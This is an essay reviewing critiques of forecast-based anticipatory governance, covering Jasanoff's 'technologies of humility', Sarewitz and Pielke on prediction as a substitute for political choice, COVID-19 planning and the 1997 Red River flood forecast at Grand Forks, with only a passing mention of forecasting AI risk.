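# Forecasting, Hubris and the Status Quo: Critiques of Forecast-Based Anticipatory Governance and Their Bearing on AI Risk

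## What forecast-based anticipatory governance is

Anticipatory governance means acting now to prepare for or shape an uncertain future. In the forecast-based version, officials estimate the probabilities of future events and set policy based on those estimates. For example, a water authority might choose the height of a river wall based on the yearly chance of a flood, and a central bank might set interest rates based on expected inflation. Forecasters now apply this method to artificial intelligence (AI) by estimating when AI systems will reach given abilities and how likely those systems are to cause serious harm.

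In *The Politics and Science of Prevision* (2020), Wenger, Jasper and Dunn Cavelty date the wish to govern the future through science to the nineteenth century, when nation states were building professional bureaucracies and gathering statistics on population, farming and trade. They say older societies had looked mainly to the past for guidance. A modern state owes part of its legitimacy to the promise that it can foresee and manage what is coming. If that is right, a dispute about forecasting is rarely only technical, because anyone who denies that officials can foresee the future also weakens one of the officials' claims to authority.

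### Forecast, projection, scenario and foresight

People use these four words loosely, and much of the argument turns on the differences. Floods can illustrate all of them.

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or of how probable an event is, usually with a date, such as "There is a 30 per cent chance that the river will overflow before Sunday." By Sunday everyone knows whether the river overflowed, but it takes many such forecasts to show whether the forecaster's probabilities are accurate.

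A projection is a model's result under stated assumptions, which the modeller does not claim will hold. In 2004 Britain's Office of Science and Technology published *Future Flooding*, in which about 60 experts estimated what floods would cost in the 2080s if flood policy and spending stayed as they were. Water Power Magazine reported that the estimated increase in annual losses ranged from under $1.8 billion to about $47.9 billion. The experts were not claiming that policy would stay the same. The government's chief scientific adviser, David King, saw the results as a reason to change it and warned that doing nothing was not an option.

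Those two figures differ because they come from different scenarios. A scenario describes a possible future, often one of several, and may have no probability attached. The British team used four, which differed in how far countries governed themselves alone or together and in whether people's values were consumerist or community-minded. The low figure comes from a scenario called Local Stewardship, with medium-low greenhouse gas emissions, and the high one from World Markets, with high emissions. A planner can ask how a drainage system would cope in either scenario without deciding which is more likely.

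Foresight is organised thinking about several possible futures that does not try to settle which will occur. The British exercise as a whole was foresight because it was meant to compare what government and business could do across the four worlds. Fuerth and Faber (2012), in *Anticipatory Governance Practical Upgrades*, give an American example of missing foresight. People had known for decades that the levees protecting New Orleans were inadequate, and could have acted without knowing when Hurricane Katrina would strike, but efforts to draw attention to the problem failed.

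Climate scientists carefully distinguish projections from forecasts. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms* repeats the definitions used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body. A climate prediction is an estimate of how the climate will actually develop, usually given in probabilities, while a climate projection depends on an emissions scenario. The IPCC (2014) adds that its baseline scenarios, which assume no new climate policy, are "not intended to be predictions". This distinction is easily lost when people use the figures. A minister who quotes $47.9 billion without the words "if policy does not change" has turned a projection into a forecast, and an objection to the minister's claim does not necessarily apply to the modellers' work.

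### Two meanings of one name

*Four approaches to anticipatory climate governance* (Muiderman, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) defines anticipatory governance broadly, as governing in the present to adapt to or shape uncertain futures. The term covers at least two rather different programmes.

Leon Fuerth, who was national security adviser to US Vice President Al Gore, complained that American government went from one crisis to the next with institutions designed for a slower age. Fuerth proposed reforming the White House by adding a foresight staff connected to policymaking, networks that let agencies work on a shared mission, and feedback to check whether policies were doing what their makers expected. Fuerth (2009), in *Foresight and anticipatory governance*, defined the purpose as reducing risk. Fuerth and Faber credit the name "anticipatory governance" to a former student, Neil Padukone,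 who used it in a December 2008 email about reforming Indian intelligence after the Mumbai attacks.

David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, uses the term differently. In *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2010), he describes it as a capacity spread through society to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". This condition refers to a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge set out in 1980. Early on, a technology can still develop in many ways, but people know too little about its effects to choose well. By the time they know more, investment and vested interests have ruled out most of the options.

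One answer to Collingridge's problem would be to forecast better. Sarewitz (2011), in *Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, quotes the science policy scholar Harvey Brooks arguing for this in 1976. Brooks thought technology assessment should ideally forecast all of a technology's consequences, at least in probabilities, and leave politicians to use those forecasts to choose among policies. This is the pure form of forecast-based anticipatory governance, and Guston rejects it. He derives "anticipation" from Latin words for taking possession of something beforehand, and insists that it is not a synonym for "predict".

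Guston's programme combined foresight, public engagement and collaboration between social scientists and laboratory researchers. Its main test bed was nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Two examples show that its exercises could be run without probability estimates. At one workshop, Guston's centre imagined futures with a laboratory that was developing a table-top device to detect disease before symptoms appear, and the laboratory's researchers changed the focus of their work afterwards. In 2008 the centre also brought lay citizens together at six sites across the United States to discuss human enhancement. Sarewitz reports that the participants remained hopeful about the technologies after a month of deliberation, but that it left them more worried about risks and about who would get access.

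### Four approaches to the future

The field extends beyond these two programmes. Muiderman and colleagues identified four approaches in a review of 144 articles, most of them on climate, sustainability or new technology. They searched a database of scholarly articles for the term "anticipatory governance", followed up the references, and added related work that does not use the term. In each article, they looked at how far the writers think anyone can know the future, what they want people to do now, and what they hope to achieve by it.

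| Approach | What people can know | What they do now | What they aim at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable futures | Part of the future, with probabilities, from patterns in the past | Plan strategically and set priorities, led by experts and officials | Reduce future risks |
| Plausible futures | That several futures are possible, with no way to rank them or pick the likeliest | Build preparedness, with scientists and the public deliberating together | Steer through uncertainty and adapt |
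| Pluralistic futures | Very little; different groups imagine different worlds | Bring people together to imagine alternatives and mobilise for them | Create new and transformed futures |
| Performative futures | Nothing firm; every claim about the future is a political act in the present | Examine who makes such claims and how they affect present choices | Expose the political effects |

A performative forecast changes what people do, and so helps bring about or prevent what it describes. If surveyors announce that a riverside district will be unliveable by 2050, lenders may refuse mortgages there and owners may stop repairing their houses, so the district may decay even if it never floods.

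The approaches share many tools but differ in their aims. Modellers can use the same flood model to assign a probability to each outcome or to explore a set of outcomes without ranking them. People use scenario workshops to prepare for several futures or to invent a better one, though those with the second aim also like games, exhibitions and interactive theatre. Muiderman (2022), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Sustainable Futures*, a thesis that reprints the review, treats the approaches as ideal types without hard boundaries. In later fieldwork, Muiderman found that most practitioners mix them.

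Muiderman and colleagues use Fuerth's work as a main illustration of the probable-futures approach, but Fuerth and Faber write that foresight is not prediction, and they would keep prediction out of policymaking whenever possible. Their basic unit is the "future contingency of interest", a plausible event described without any certainty about its form or timing, which they state is not a forecast. The classification still makes some sense, because Fuerth aims to reduce risk through planning by officials near the top of government. But Fuerth's work shows that a person can distrust point predictions and still believe that experts can anticipate events and act early. Objections to managing the future from the centre therefore apply to Fuerth much more than objections to false precision do.

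### The critics and their two charges

The critics mostly object to predicting probable futures, and their arguments don't rule out thinking ahead in other ways. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology at the Harvard Kennedy School, coined the term "technologies of hubris" for predictive methods, such as risk assessment, that serve management and control under high uncertainty. Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar at Arizona State who helped build the programme there, calls it futile to "first predict, then take action". Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, has worked with Sarewitz on how predictions come to substitute for political choices.

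Some critics extend their objections to plausible futures. The most thorough is the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, of the Technical University of Darmstadt. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann complains that people who give up prediction often keep looking for a slightly weaker kind of knowledge of the future, as if preparation required it. Learner drivers need only know the world as it is to prepare for a child running into the road. Guston is therefore both a critic of prediction and a target of these critics, and Guston's *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) replies to the accusation that the programme shares the hubris of the science it studies. Writers who favour pluralistic futures have a different objection to plausibility. Muiderman reports that they find the idea too closely tied to the present, because people judge what is plausible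 by what they already know.

Nordmann and the pluralists make different kinds of criticism, and the same difference runs through the whole literature. One charge is that forecasters, or the officials who use their work, show hubris by claiming more knowledge of the future or more control over it than they have. The other is that governing by forecast preserves the status quo, which can mean the existing distribution of power, existing institutions or existing policy, depending on the critic. Aykut and colleagues come close to the second charge in their introduction to an issue of *Science & Technology Studies*, where they write that knowledge about the future makes it governable but risks closing down political possibilities.

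The charges of hubris and of preserving the status quo call for different evidence. Testing for hubris means comparing what forecasters claimed with what they could have known and with what happened. Testing for preservation of the status quo means finding out which options dropped off the agenda, who benefited, and whether the forecast contributed to their removal. Critics often make both charges together, and a forecast may well deserve both, but it can also deserve only one.

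Suppose a consultant tells the council of a river town that the lower district will certainly be under water by 2040. This forecast is badly overconfident, because the models give a wide range of dates and a fair chance that the district survives the century. Based on the forecast, the consultant urges the council to buy out the landowners, move the residents uphill and return the floodplain to the river. This policy would overturn the town's pattern of ownership and thirty years of planning decisions.

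Now suppose the council asks its own engineers instead. They put the yearly chance of a serious flood somewhere between one in 500 and one in 50, explain why they cannot narrow the range, and publish their data. It is hard to call that hubris. But the council has asked them only how high to build the existing wall. Nobody has asked whether developers should keep building behind it, or why the cheapest rented housing is on the lowest ground, and the engineers' careful range gives the council a respectable reason to discuss only the wall. More accurate hydrology would correct the consultant's forecast, but it would not put the building permits or the tenants on the council's agenda.

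## Jasanoff's argument that predictive methods are hubris

The engineers in the river town gave an honest estimate, but the council still talked only about the wall. In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff (2003) offers an explanation of how that happens. She also makes a charge of overconfidence, which would not apply to those engineers. She starts from two decades of disasters: the gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986, the contamination of blood supplies with the AIDS virus, and "mad cow" disease. She sees them as signs that people had become much better at building vast technological systems than at predicting or controlling them.

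Jasanoff uses "technologies" to mean methods, or habits of thought that institutions adopt. She names three technologies of hubris: risk assessment, which estimates how likely a hazard is and how much harm it would do; cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a policy's gains and losses, usually in money; and climate modelling. She writes that governments developed such methods to reassure the public and to keep science and industry running. Jasanoff (2007) brought the phrase to *Nature* readers in a one-page essay also titled *Technologies of Humility*.

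### The premises and the cases

Jasanoff does not number her premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Governments use predictive methods to manage technologies even where uncertainty is high.
2. Analysts who use these methods concentrate on hazards they can define and measure. Their rigour makes the results look complete, so people become overconfident.
3. Analysts make value judgements when they decide what to measure. Because they present the results as objective, the public never debates those judgements, and people who object in other terms struggle to get a hearing.
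4. After a failure, institutions tend to accept only the lessons that fit the assumptions they started with.
5. A democracy should decide openly what its technologies are for and who may be harmed by them, even when nobody can predict the outcome.
6. Governments therefore need other methods, alongside the predictive ones, that raise these questions.

Jasanoff's criticisms do not imply that forecasts are usually wrong, and a good record of accuracy does not fully answer them. A risk assessor can be right about every hazard in a study and still mislead people who think the study covers every hazard. Her claim about false completeness is a charge of hubris, while her claims about hidden value judgements and selective lessons are closer to the charge of preserving the status quo, meaning existing policies and the institutions that make them.

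Her main example of a frame that resists challenge is chemical testing. She writes that toxicologists kept refining their tests but still assumed that people are exposed to one chemical at a time. Suppose regulators set a safe daily limit for each of ten solvents, and a factory worker breathes in half the limit of each. Each exposure counts as safe on its own. But if all ten solvents damage the liver in the same way and their effects add up, the combined exposure is equivalent to five times the limit for a single solvent. Measuring each solvent more precisely would not reveal this.

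She makes the assumption sound more fixed than it was. In 1986 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued guidelines on chemical mixtures that included sums like the one above, and a 1996 law required the agency to consider the combined effects of pesticides that do harm in the same way. Her description was largely fair, since testing one chemical at a time remained the usual practice, but the two changes show that regulators can widen a frame while continuing to use risk assessment.

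Jasanoff's example of selective learning is Bhopal, where thousands of people died when an American-designed plant released methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas. According to Jasanoff, the international chemical industry then improved its internal accounting and its communication about risks, but developed no new methods for assessing what can go wrong when a company moves a technology into a very different industrial culture. Such an assessment might cover who would maintain the plant's safety equipment, whether local inspectors could shut the plant, and who lived next to it.

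Jasanoff doesn't document the claim that no such methods appeared, and it would be hard to prove. Her article contains some evidence that institutions do learn. After disasters involving methyl isocyanate and the pollutants dioxin and PCBs, people discovered how little anyone knew about the long-term effects of many hazardous chemicals, and demanded more accountability for the science behind regulation. Before the disasters, regulators had not seen the need for information about those effects.

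The claim about hidden value judgements has better support, partly because Jasanoff had already written a book about the committees that advise American regulators. Advisers on toxic air pollution, for example, may have to define a "maximally-exposed person", who could be an adult who lives beside the factory for seventy years or a child who plays there after school. Toxicology can inform that choice, but it can't settle how cautious the rule should be or how much the factory should spend on pollution controls. A discussion about the definition also excludes the question of a neighbour who wants to know why the factory is there at all.

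Both of Jasanoff's detailed cases concern chemicals. She gives no comparable case for cost-benefit analysis or climate modelling. Climate modelling fits her description less well, because climate scientists state the emissions assumptions behind their projections. They can still frame the problem narrowly by choosing which emissions paths to model, but Jasanoff would need to show that they have done so.

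### Four questions to ask alongside a forecast

Technologies of humility are methods for dealing with what people don't know or can't control. Jasanoff organises them around framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning, and pairs each with a plain question.

The framing question is "What is the purpose?" Officials who believe that violence is genetic may stop looking for social causes they could change. People nearly always disagree about the right frame when facts are uncertain, yet Jasanoff finds that few governments have a systematic way to revise their original frame.

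Vulnerability concerns who will be hurt. Risk analysts often sort people by physical traits such as age, sex or genetic predisposition, and miss the social reasons some cope better than others. Two neighbours of the same age and health may face the same flood, but the one with a car and a sister inland can leave more easily. Jasanoff discussed this in a lecture in December 2005, a few months after Hurricane Katrina. openDemocracy's notice for the lecture, *The Foresight Saga* (2005), observes that people evidently knew more about the physical risks of such a hurricane than about the social ones.

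Jasanoff's question about distribution is who benefits. She complains that governments often bring in ethics committees at the end, to reassure the public, and that "ethics" leaves out many of the economic changes that follow a new technology. She lists several failed attempts to do better. European policymakers briefly considered assessing the social and economic effects of biotechnology, then dropped the idea. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. President Clinton told federal agencies in 1994 to develop strategies for environmental justice, with few dramatic results. These examples point to a lack of political will more than to a flaw in predictive methods, since the Office of Technology Assessment could have studied who would gain and who would lose if Congress had kept it open.

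Finally, learning raises the question of how anyone can know. After a leak, engineers may blame a valve while neighbours blame cuts to maintenance staff, and both may be right. Jasanoff thinks theorists have too readily assumed that the lesson of a failure is clear and that institutions only have to accept it. She wants people to compare competing explanations in public.

Jasanoff offers technologies of humility "to complement the predictive approaches", so a council that followed her advice would keep its engineers and ask them more questions. She thinks public participation should be routine, but not that it is enough. People may lack the money or specialised knowledge to use it, and it may come too late to change the options. Officials who run a hearing in the language of risk assessment may also exclude the objections it was supposed to bring out.

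Openness can also inflame a dispute. In 1998 Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama added a last-minute amendment to a spending bill, requiring public access to federally funded research. He wanted the data from a Harvard study of fine particles in the air, which the Environmental Protection Agency had used in 1997 to justify a strict standard. Jasanoff sees the amendment as a way to attack scientific findings on political grounds. She is also modest about her own proposal and compares its four points to pebbles thrown into a pond, "with untested force". Whether her diagnosis is right doesn't depend on how well methods of this kind work in practice.

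### One hundred deaths

A simple calculation shows why distribution matters. Suppose a government can dispose of toxic waste in two ways. It can burn the waste, which spreads a small risk across a region of a million people, each of whom then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from the pollution. Or it can bury the waste beside a town of 10,000, where each resident has a 1 in 100 chance of dying and nobody elsewhere faces any risk. To find the expected number of deaths, an analyst multiplies the number of people by the risk to each:

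- Burning: 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 deaths
- Burying: 10,000 × 1/100 = 100 deaths

If the analyst values each death at $10 million, the loss is $1 billion under both options. The townspeople would not see the options as equal. They would ask why the government had picked their town, whether they could refuse, and why they should bear the risk so that the region's other 990,000 people could get rid of their waste. More precise risk estimates would not answer these questions.

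The total number of expected deaths also doesn't show whether people would die separately or together. If each of a town's 10,000 residents faces a 1 in 100 risk, about a hundred of them could die separately over the years, or there could be a 1 in 100 chance of a single accident that kills them all. Both cases give 100 expected deaths and the same risk to each person, but in the second the most likely result is that nobody dies.

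Risk analysts have a reply to the problem of distribution, which is to give more weight to some harms than to others. Economists often set these weights by income, so that a loss counts for more in a poor town than in a rich one. Another way is to penalise concentrated risk by raising each person's risk to some power, *k*, before adding up. If *k* is 1, the sum gives expected deaths and the two options tie. If *k* is 2, they come apart:

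- Burning: 1,000,000 × (1/10,000)² = 0.01
- Burying: 10,000 × (1/100)² = 1

Burying the waste then looks a hundred times worse, or ten times worse if *k* is 1.5. An analyst can therefore represent the townspeople's complaint, so risk analysis doesn't have to ignore distribution.

But data on deaths cannot determine what *k* should be. The epidemiologist Jay Kaufman describes the same kind of choice in Boston Review's *Reaping What We Sow*, a response to Jasanoff. He says that only a value judgement can settle whether a government should try to raise the average on some measure of well-being or keep anyone from falling below a critical level. If the analyst picks *k* and mentions it in an appendix, Jasanoff's complaint about hidden judgements applies in full. Debating the weight in a legislature could instead bring the political disagreement into the open, perhaps more clearly than a general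 promise of fairness would.

Analysts can avoid choosing a weight by publishing a separate estimate for each group, so that everyone can see the town's 1 in 100. Jasanoff is wary of this too, arguing that such groupings overlook differences within each group and reduce people to statistics, leaving out their history, where they live and whom they can rely on. Analysts can partly fix this by grouping people by housing or income as well as by age, and she acknowledges that some had begun to consider socio-economic factors. The rest of her objection is too broad, because it would also count against any policy for a million people, which has to treat many of them alike, and against a citizens' panel, in which twenty members speak for a whole region.

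Jasanoff's claim that people should take part in analysing their own vulnerability is stronger. The residents may know things the analysts do not, such as which wells they use in summer. Taking part could also give them some influence over the decision, whereas an accurate table may inform them fully without giving them any power to stop it.

### Whether the method or its users are overconfident

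The methods may be sound but misused. A contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's *Control in Crisis* takes roughly this view of predictive algorithms, arguing that they reveal only probabilities and that people become falsely certain when they forget this. If that is the whole problem, analysts could solve it by reporting their results more carefully. Jasanoff attributes the overconfidence to the methods, but she also says that vague, long-term risks get least attention in "cultures given to technological optimism", which puts some of the blame on the users.

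Part of the fault does lie in the method, because an error range covers only the uncertainties included in the model. Suppose a toxicologist reports a range for the safe dose of one solvent. The range allows for the small number of animals tested and the differences between animals and people. It does not account for the nine other solvents the worker is also breathing in, because those are not in the model. Even a reader who remembers that the figures are uncertain will underestimate the danger if the range is all they have. The toxicologist can add a warning about mixtures, but the warning has no number, and a busy official may leave it out of the summary. In that case the official may have shown hubris, but the toxicologist has not.

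Jasanoff's cases show that predictive methods can encourage overconfidence, but not how often they do, or that decisions would have been better without these methods. She collects disasters and does not count the chemicals that tests kept off the market or the plants that engineers made safer after a risk assessment. Such successes rarely make the news.

As Jasanoff recognises, the disasters can also be explained in more than one way. She reports that American theorists have often blamed avoidable mistakes, especially in large organisations, while the German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that risk is built into the way modern societies use technology. Her argument needs something closer to Beck's view. If a spacecraft is lost because managers ignored their engineers, better managers using the same predictive methods might save the next one.

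### The pandemic as a test

Jasanoff applied the argument to COVID-19 in Boston Review's *Uncertainty*, a 2021 issue that opened with a forum on her work. She examined three examples of pandemic planning: the Global Health Security Index, which rates countries' readiness; an Obama administration playbook; and an April 2020 editorial in which the public health expert Harvey Fineberg called for unified national command. She rated them highly as plans but asked how well they would work in a world where people should expect the unexpected. In her view, planners had overestimated how certain their predictions were and how much they could control.

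*Fallacies, hard truths and lessons learned*, Harvard Kennedy School's account of a comparative study Jasanoff worked on, reports that the United States ranked first in preparedness, resources and expertise, yet led the world in number of deaths and had almost 2,000 times as many cases per million people as Taiwan. The researchers called the belief that "a playbook can manage a plague" a fallacy, because a playbook works only if the important players agree on it and do their part. The American record shows that the ranking missed something important, but it doesn't establish that humility was what was missing, and the forum's four respondents proposed other explanations.

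The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, in Boston Review's *The Contours of Ignorance*, distinguishes unavoidable ignorance from ignorance that results from choices about what to study. Early in the pandemic, governments relied heavily on models from Imperial College London and the University of Washington. Pamuk says these models focused on short-term health effects and neglected the economic and social effects of policies such as lockdowns. Researchers also did too little to find out how the disease, lockdowns and school closures affected people of different races and classes, although they could have studied all of these effects. Pamuk fears that officials who respond to such gaps by speaking of humility will excuse themselves for not knowing what they could have found out.

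In *Final Response*, Jasanoff replies that choices about what to study are what she means by framing. She also says that by humility she means institutions and a collective practice of reflection, through which a society asks why it keeps making the same mistakes, rather than an attitude. In her account, well-intentioned experts kept trying to fill gaps in biological knowledge when they should have worried about the political conditions their decisions would meet.

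That answers the suggestion that Jasanoff had overlooked chosen ignorance. Testing one chemical at a time was already an example of it in 2003. Her answer does less to address Pamuk's worry about excuses, because officials can use the word "humility" without creating any of the institutions. A fair rule would require an official who says nobody could have known to show that nobody could have found out. Pamuk's remedy relies partly on better prediction. If planners had measured trust and political division, they might have better forecast how many people would refuse a vaccine.

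Kaufman objects more fundamentally. Taiwan and New Zealand controlled the virus much better than the United States did. Kaufman blames an American ideology of individual freedom that has weakened support for anything public, and doubts that the other two countries did better because their officials were humbler or less sure of their predictions. Kaufman also points out that the United States had over 244 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 150 in Cuba and 93 in Vietnam, which are both much poorer. On this account, the governors of Florida and Texas blocked mask orders in schools because they had different priorities, not because they misjudged a probability.

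The death rates can't establish that ideology was the cause, because the countries also differed in the age of their populations and in how strictly they closed their borders, and Taiwan and New Zealand are islands. But Kaufman's point about the governors does weaken overconfidence as an explanation, since people who agree completely about a risk can still disagree about whether to require masks. It also supports Jasanoff's separate complaint that planners hide political questions. The playbook assumed that Americans would put politics aside in an emergency. The comparative study Jasanoff worked on also comes close to Kaufman's explanation, since it found that countries with a strong sense of collective responsibility did better.

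Alexandre White, a sociologist of medicine, thinks "hubris" is too general a word for what goes wrong. Boston Review's *The Lives of Others* describes White's example, an international conference on cholera in Constantinople in 1866. The year before, an outbreak in Mecca had spread to Egypt and then Europe. The French delegates proposed that if cholera broke out in Mecca again, governments should stop all ships to and from Arabian ports, which would have left Muslim pilgrims to cross the desert on foot or stay in Mecca. Muslim delegates warned that tens of thousands could die, and that cholera could still reach Egypt by land. The conference adopted the plan anyway. No epidemic broke out in Mecca that year, so nobody had to carry it out.

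The main objection to the French plan for a shipping ban was that it put pilgrims' lives at risk to protect Europeans. A perfect forecast would not have removed that objection, though the French may well have been overconfident about what the ban would achieve. The Muslim delegates said that nobody would have considered doing the same to a European population. White traces this way of thinking to a belief in Western superiority, and argues that humility is not enough unless planners also value other people's lives as much as their own. The delegates made their case at the conference and lost, which supports Jasanoff's own doubts about relying on participation.

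The sociologist Jana Bacevic attributes failures of prediction to limits on what people can imagine. *Why do we fail to predict* recalls that scientists from East and West had discussed Yugoslavia's future since the 1960s, and that a few had warned of its violent end, but most were still taken by surprise in the 1990s. Bacevic thinks they knew enough to foresee the war but could not imagine a future that required them to act. In *What can we (not) know about the future?*, Bacevic (2026) names one cause "epistemic attachment". People who try to predict the future of a political order usually belong to it, and tend to assume that the concepts they use to describe it will last. Bacevic suggests that they also ask what they cannot learn from their analysis. For example, an economist in Belgrade in 1985 could have put a wide margin of error on every forecast of Yugoslav output for 1995 without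 considering that Yugoslavia might not exist by then.

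## Sarewitz and Pielke on prediction as a substitute for political choice

Jasanoff explains how predictive methods can hide a political choice, but says less about why politicians keep paying for more predictions. Sarewitz and Pielke (1999), in *Prediction in science and policy*, think the arrangement benefits both scientists, who get money to study a problem, and politicians, who get a reason to put off dealing with it. On their account, funding predictions preserves the status quo, in the sense of existing policy.

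A year later, a chapter of the same title appeared in *Prediction* (Sarewitz, Pielke and Byerly, 2000), alongside ten case studies on subjects from daily weather and asteroid impacts to acid rain and nuclear waste. In their summary, the editors call the idea that predictive science can simplify decisions "deeply appealing in principle, but deeply problematic in practice".

### Two kinds of prediction

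Astronomers who predict the date of an eclipse are also testing their theory of gravity. If the eclipse doesn't happen when predicted, the theory or the measurements are wrong. Sarewitz and Pielke treat this kind of testing as the traditional use of prediction in science. It works because the laws involved don't depend on time or place, so anyone who knows the length of a pendulum and the strength of gravity can work out how fast it will swing.

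More recently, scientists have used large data sets and computer models to predict particular events in complex systems. Floods are more likely on a flood plain than on a hillside, but a flood forecaster tries to work out which flood plain will flood, on what day and how badly. The answer is contingent, meaning that it depends on earlier events that could have gone otherwise, such as a late blizzard. Sarewitz and Pielke repeat a warning from the historian of science Naomi Oreskes and her colleagues that a model can match the past and still fail to predict the future, because small errors in the data may grow over time and the system itself may change.

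Sarewitz and Pielke argue that this newer kind of prediction owes its authority to the older one. Physicists earned public trust through centuries of successful tests. Because earth scientists also "predict", politicians trust them too, although nobody had rigorously evaluated how much their predictions help society. Success in predicting eclipses is no reason to trust an estimate of how water will move under a Nevada mountain for the next ten thousand years.

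The distinction is less sharp than they make it. An eclipse is also a particular event at a particular time and place, and astronomers can predict it because few things disturb the moon's motion. Weather is far messier, but forecasters have earned trust by checking their forecasts against it every day. Trust may depend mostly on how often people can check a forecast, and nobody can check one about nuclear waste in time to use the result.

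### How research can replace a decision

The exchange between scientists and politicians runs roughly like this:

1. An environmental problem arises, and every serious remedy would be costly or unpopular.
2. Politicians ask scientists to reduce the uncertainty, hoping that the facts will point to a "rational" policy and spare them an argument about values.
3. Scientists have better data and faster computers than before, so they are increasingly confident that they can make the prediction. They also need funding.
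4. The government pays for the research, and politicians present it as action on the problem.
5. The hard decision waits for the results.

Nobody has to be cynical for this to happen. The scientists may believe that their work will help, and the politicians may believe them.

The main example is the US Global Change Research Program. During the heat and drought of the summer of 1988, a prominent scientist told Congress that global warming had arrived. Congress responded by starting a programme whose main aim was to predict climate change to provide a scientific basis for policy. Through 1998 it appropriated more than $13 billion, not adjusted for inflation. This total doesn't show that Congress would otherwise have cut emissions. It also overstates the spending on prediction, because much of the money paid for NASA satellites that monitor the planet.

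Waiting for research can also be sensible. Suppose a state could clean up a lake now for $100 million. There is a 50 per cent chance that the pollution is harmless and a 50 per cent chance that it will eventually do $300 million of damage. A $5 million study would settle the matter, but if the pollution is harmful, it does $20 million of damage in each year of waiting. The expected costs are:

- Clean up now: $100 million
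- Never clean up: 0.5 × $300 million = $150 million
- Wait for a one-year study: $5 million + 0.5 × ($100 million + $20 million) = $65 million
- Wait for a ten-year study: $5 million + 0.5 × ($100 million + $200 million) = $155 million

The study is worth waiting for if it takes less than four and a half years. Sarewitz and Pielke worry about research that politicians expect within a year but that takes ten years or never arrives. A government that really wanted the answer could set a date after which it would act without it.

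### Six concerns

Sarewitz and Pielke don't reject prediction. They want policymakers to consider six problems before they rely on it.

1. Scientists may be unable to predict the event on a useful scale. Early optimism about predicting earthquakes faded after decades of failure.
2. People may not need the prediction. Towns can reduce hurricane damage through good planning without knowing when the next storm will come.
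3. Politicians may defer action they could take now. Sarewitz and Pielke thought large cuts in greenhouse gas emissions were already technologically feasible, and perhaps politically feasible too, but that a debate over predicted impacts was holding them up.
4. Interested parties may misuse a model whose weaknesses outsiders can't see. Powerful interests can influence the assumptions in models of how a mine will affect federal land, or what will happen when engineers add sand to a public beach.
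5. Prediction may take money and talent from monitoring, assessment and scenario-building. The article gives no specific case, but Pielke (1999), in *Nine Fallacies of Floods*, complains that the effort to predict the future climate leads people to neglect the wealth of data about the past.
6. A scientific success may do nothing for policy. Climate modellers learned a great deal in the 1990s, while the political controversy probably grew.

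Only the first of these is mainly about hubris. The second would apply even to a perfect forecast, and the third repeats the deferral argument. The third and sixth both rely on climate change, so they are not independent evidence.

The clearest failure is an earthquake forecast. In 1985 seismologists at the US Geological Survey gave a 95 per cent probability that a mid-size earthquake would strike near Parkfield, California, by 1993. Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, reports that state and national expert bodies endorsed the estimate and that no such earthquake had come by the end of 2003. It came in September 2004. Later researchers found that the seismologists had analysed the data inadequately and had not fully understood the fault. The miss alone would not refute the forecast, since a 95 per cent forecast should fail one time in twenty. Sarewitz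 suspects that the seismologists could be so confident because few people live near Parkfield, and that many more experts would have challenged the same forecast for San Francisco.

### The 49-foot forecast at Grand Forks

Pielke's best-known case is the 1997 flood on the Red River, which runs north between North Dakota and Minnesota. Many areas nearby had more than 100 inches of snow that winter. Until then, the century's highest flood at Grand Forks had been 48.8 feet, in 1979. A timetable in the National Weather Service's *Service Assessment and Hydraulic Analysis* (1998) lists what forecasters told the public in 1997.

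| Date in 1997 | Predicted crest | River level at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 47.5 feet with no more rain or snow; 49 feet with a normal amount | Not given |
| 6 April | 49 feet | About 35.7 feet |
| 14 April | 50 feet | 43.7 feet |
| 17 April, evening | 51.5 to 52 feet | 50.9 feet |
| 18 April, morning | 53 feet | 52.0 feet |
| 18 April, evening | Near 54 feet | 52.6 feet |

The river crested at 54.35 feet on 22 April, 5.35 feet above the February figure. The levees had already failed, at river levels between 51.6 and 53 feet. The flood forced 50,000 people from their homes, according to MPR News' *Flood forecasting improves after 1997 disaster* (2007). The National Weather Service's *Event Overview* puts the damage at about $4 billion, including $3.6 billion around Grand Forks, and attributes no deaths directly to the flooding. But the US Geological Survey's *1997 Floods in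 the Red River of the North and Missouri River* gives nearly $2 billion for a region that also includes part of the Missouri basin, and *Northern Plains Flooding*, an early summary from the national climate data centre (NCDC), lists eleven deaths in North Dakota and Minnesota.

The 49-foot figure began as a projection that assumed normal rain and snow for the rest of the spring. After a blizzard on 5 and 6 April pushed precipitation above the normal amount, the forecasters removed that condition but kept repeating the number for another week while they assessed the new snow. This made the projection look like a forecast.

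In *Who decides?* (1999), Pielke studied how local decision-makers had interpreted the forecast. *El Niño Policy Issues*, part of the online textbook Oceanography in the 21st Century, quotes his account of interviews with them in May 1997. Some had expected a crest between 47.5 and 49 feet. Some had taken 49 feet as the maximum, as the local newspaper did on 8 April, and others had taken it as the exact height. The rest had allowed for an error of one to six feet. Nobody could tell which margin was right, because the Weather Service had not published one.

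The National Weather Service's own records could have supplied a rough guide to the chance of a higher flood. According to its *Service Delivery* chapter, the river had equalled or exceeded the higher figure in five of the 11 earlier outlooks for East Grand Forks since 1980. A city that prepared for exactly 49 feet was therefore accepting about an even chance of a higher flood. Adding the textbook's usual error of about 10 per cent would have allowed for 53.9 feet, which was still almost half a foot too low.

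The forecast also reassured many residents, who felt ready because it was only 0.2 feet above the 1979 record, which the city had survived. The forecasters later raised it by half a foot or a foot at a time, and crews kept trying to add another foot to the levees until it was too late to move people and equipment to save other neighbourhoods.

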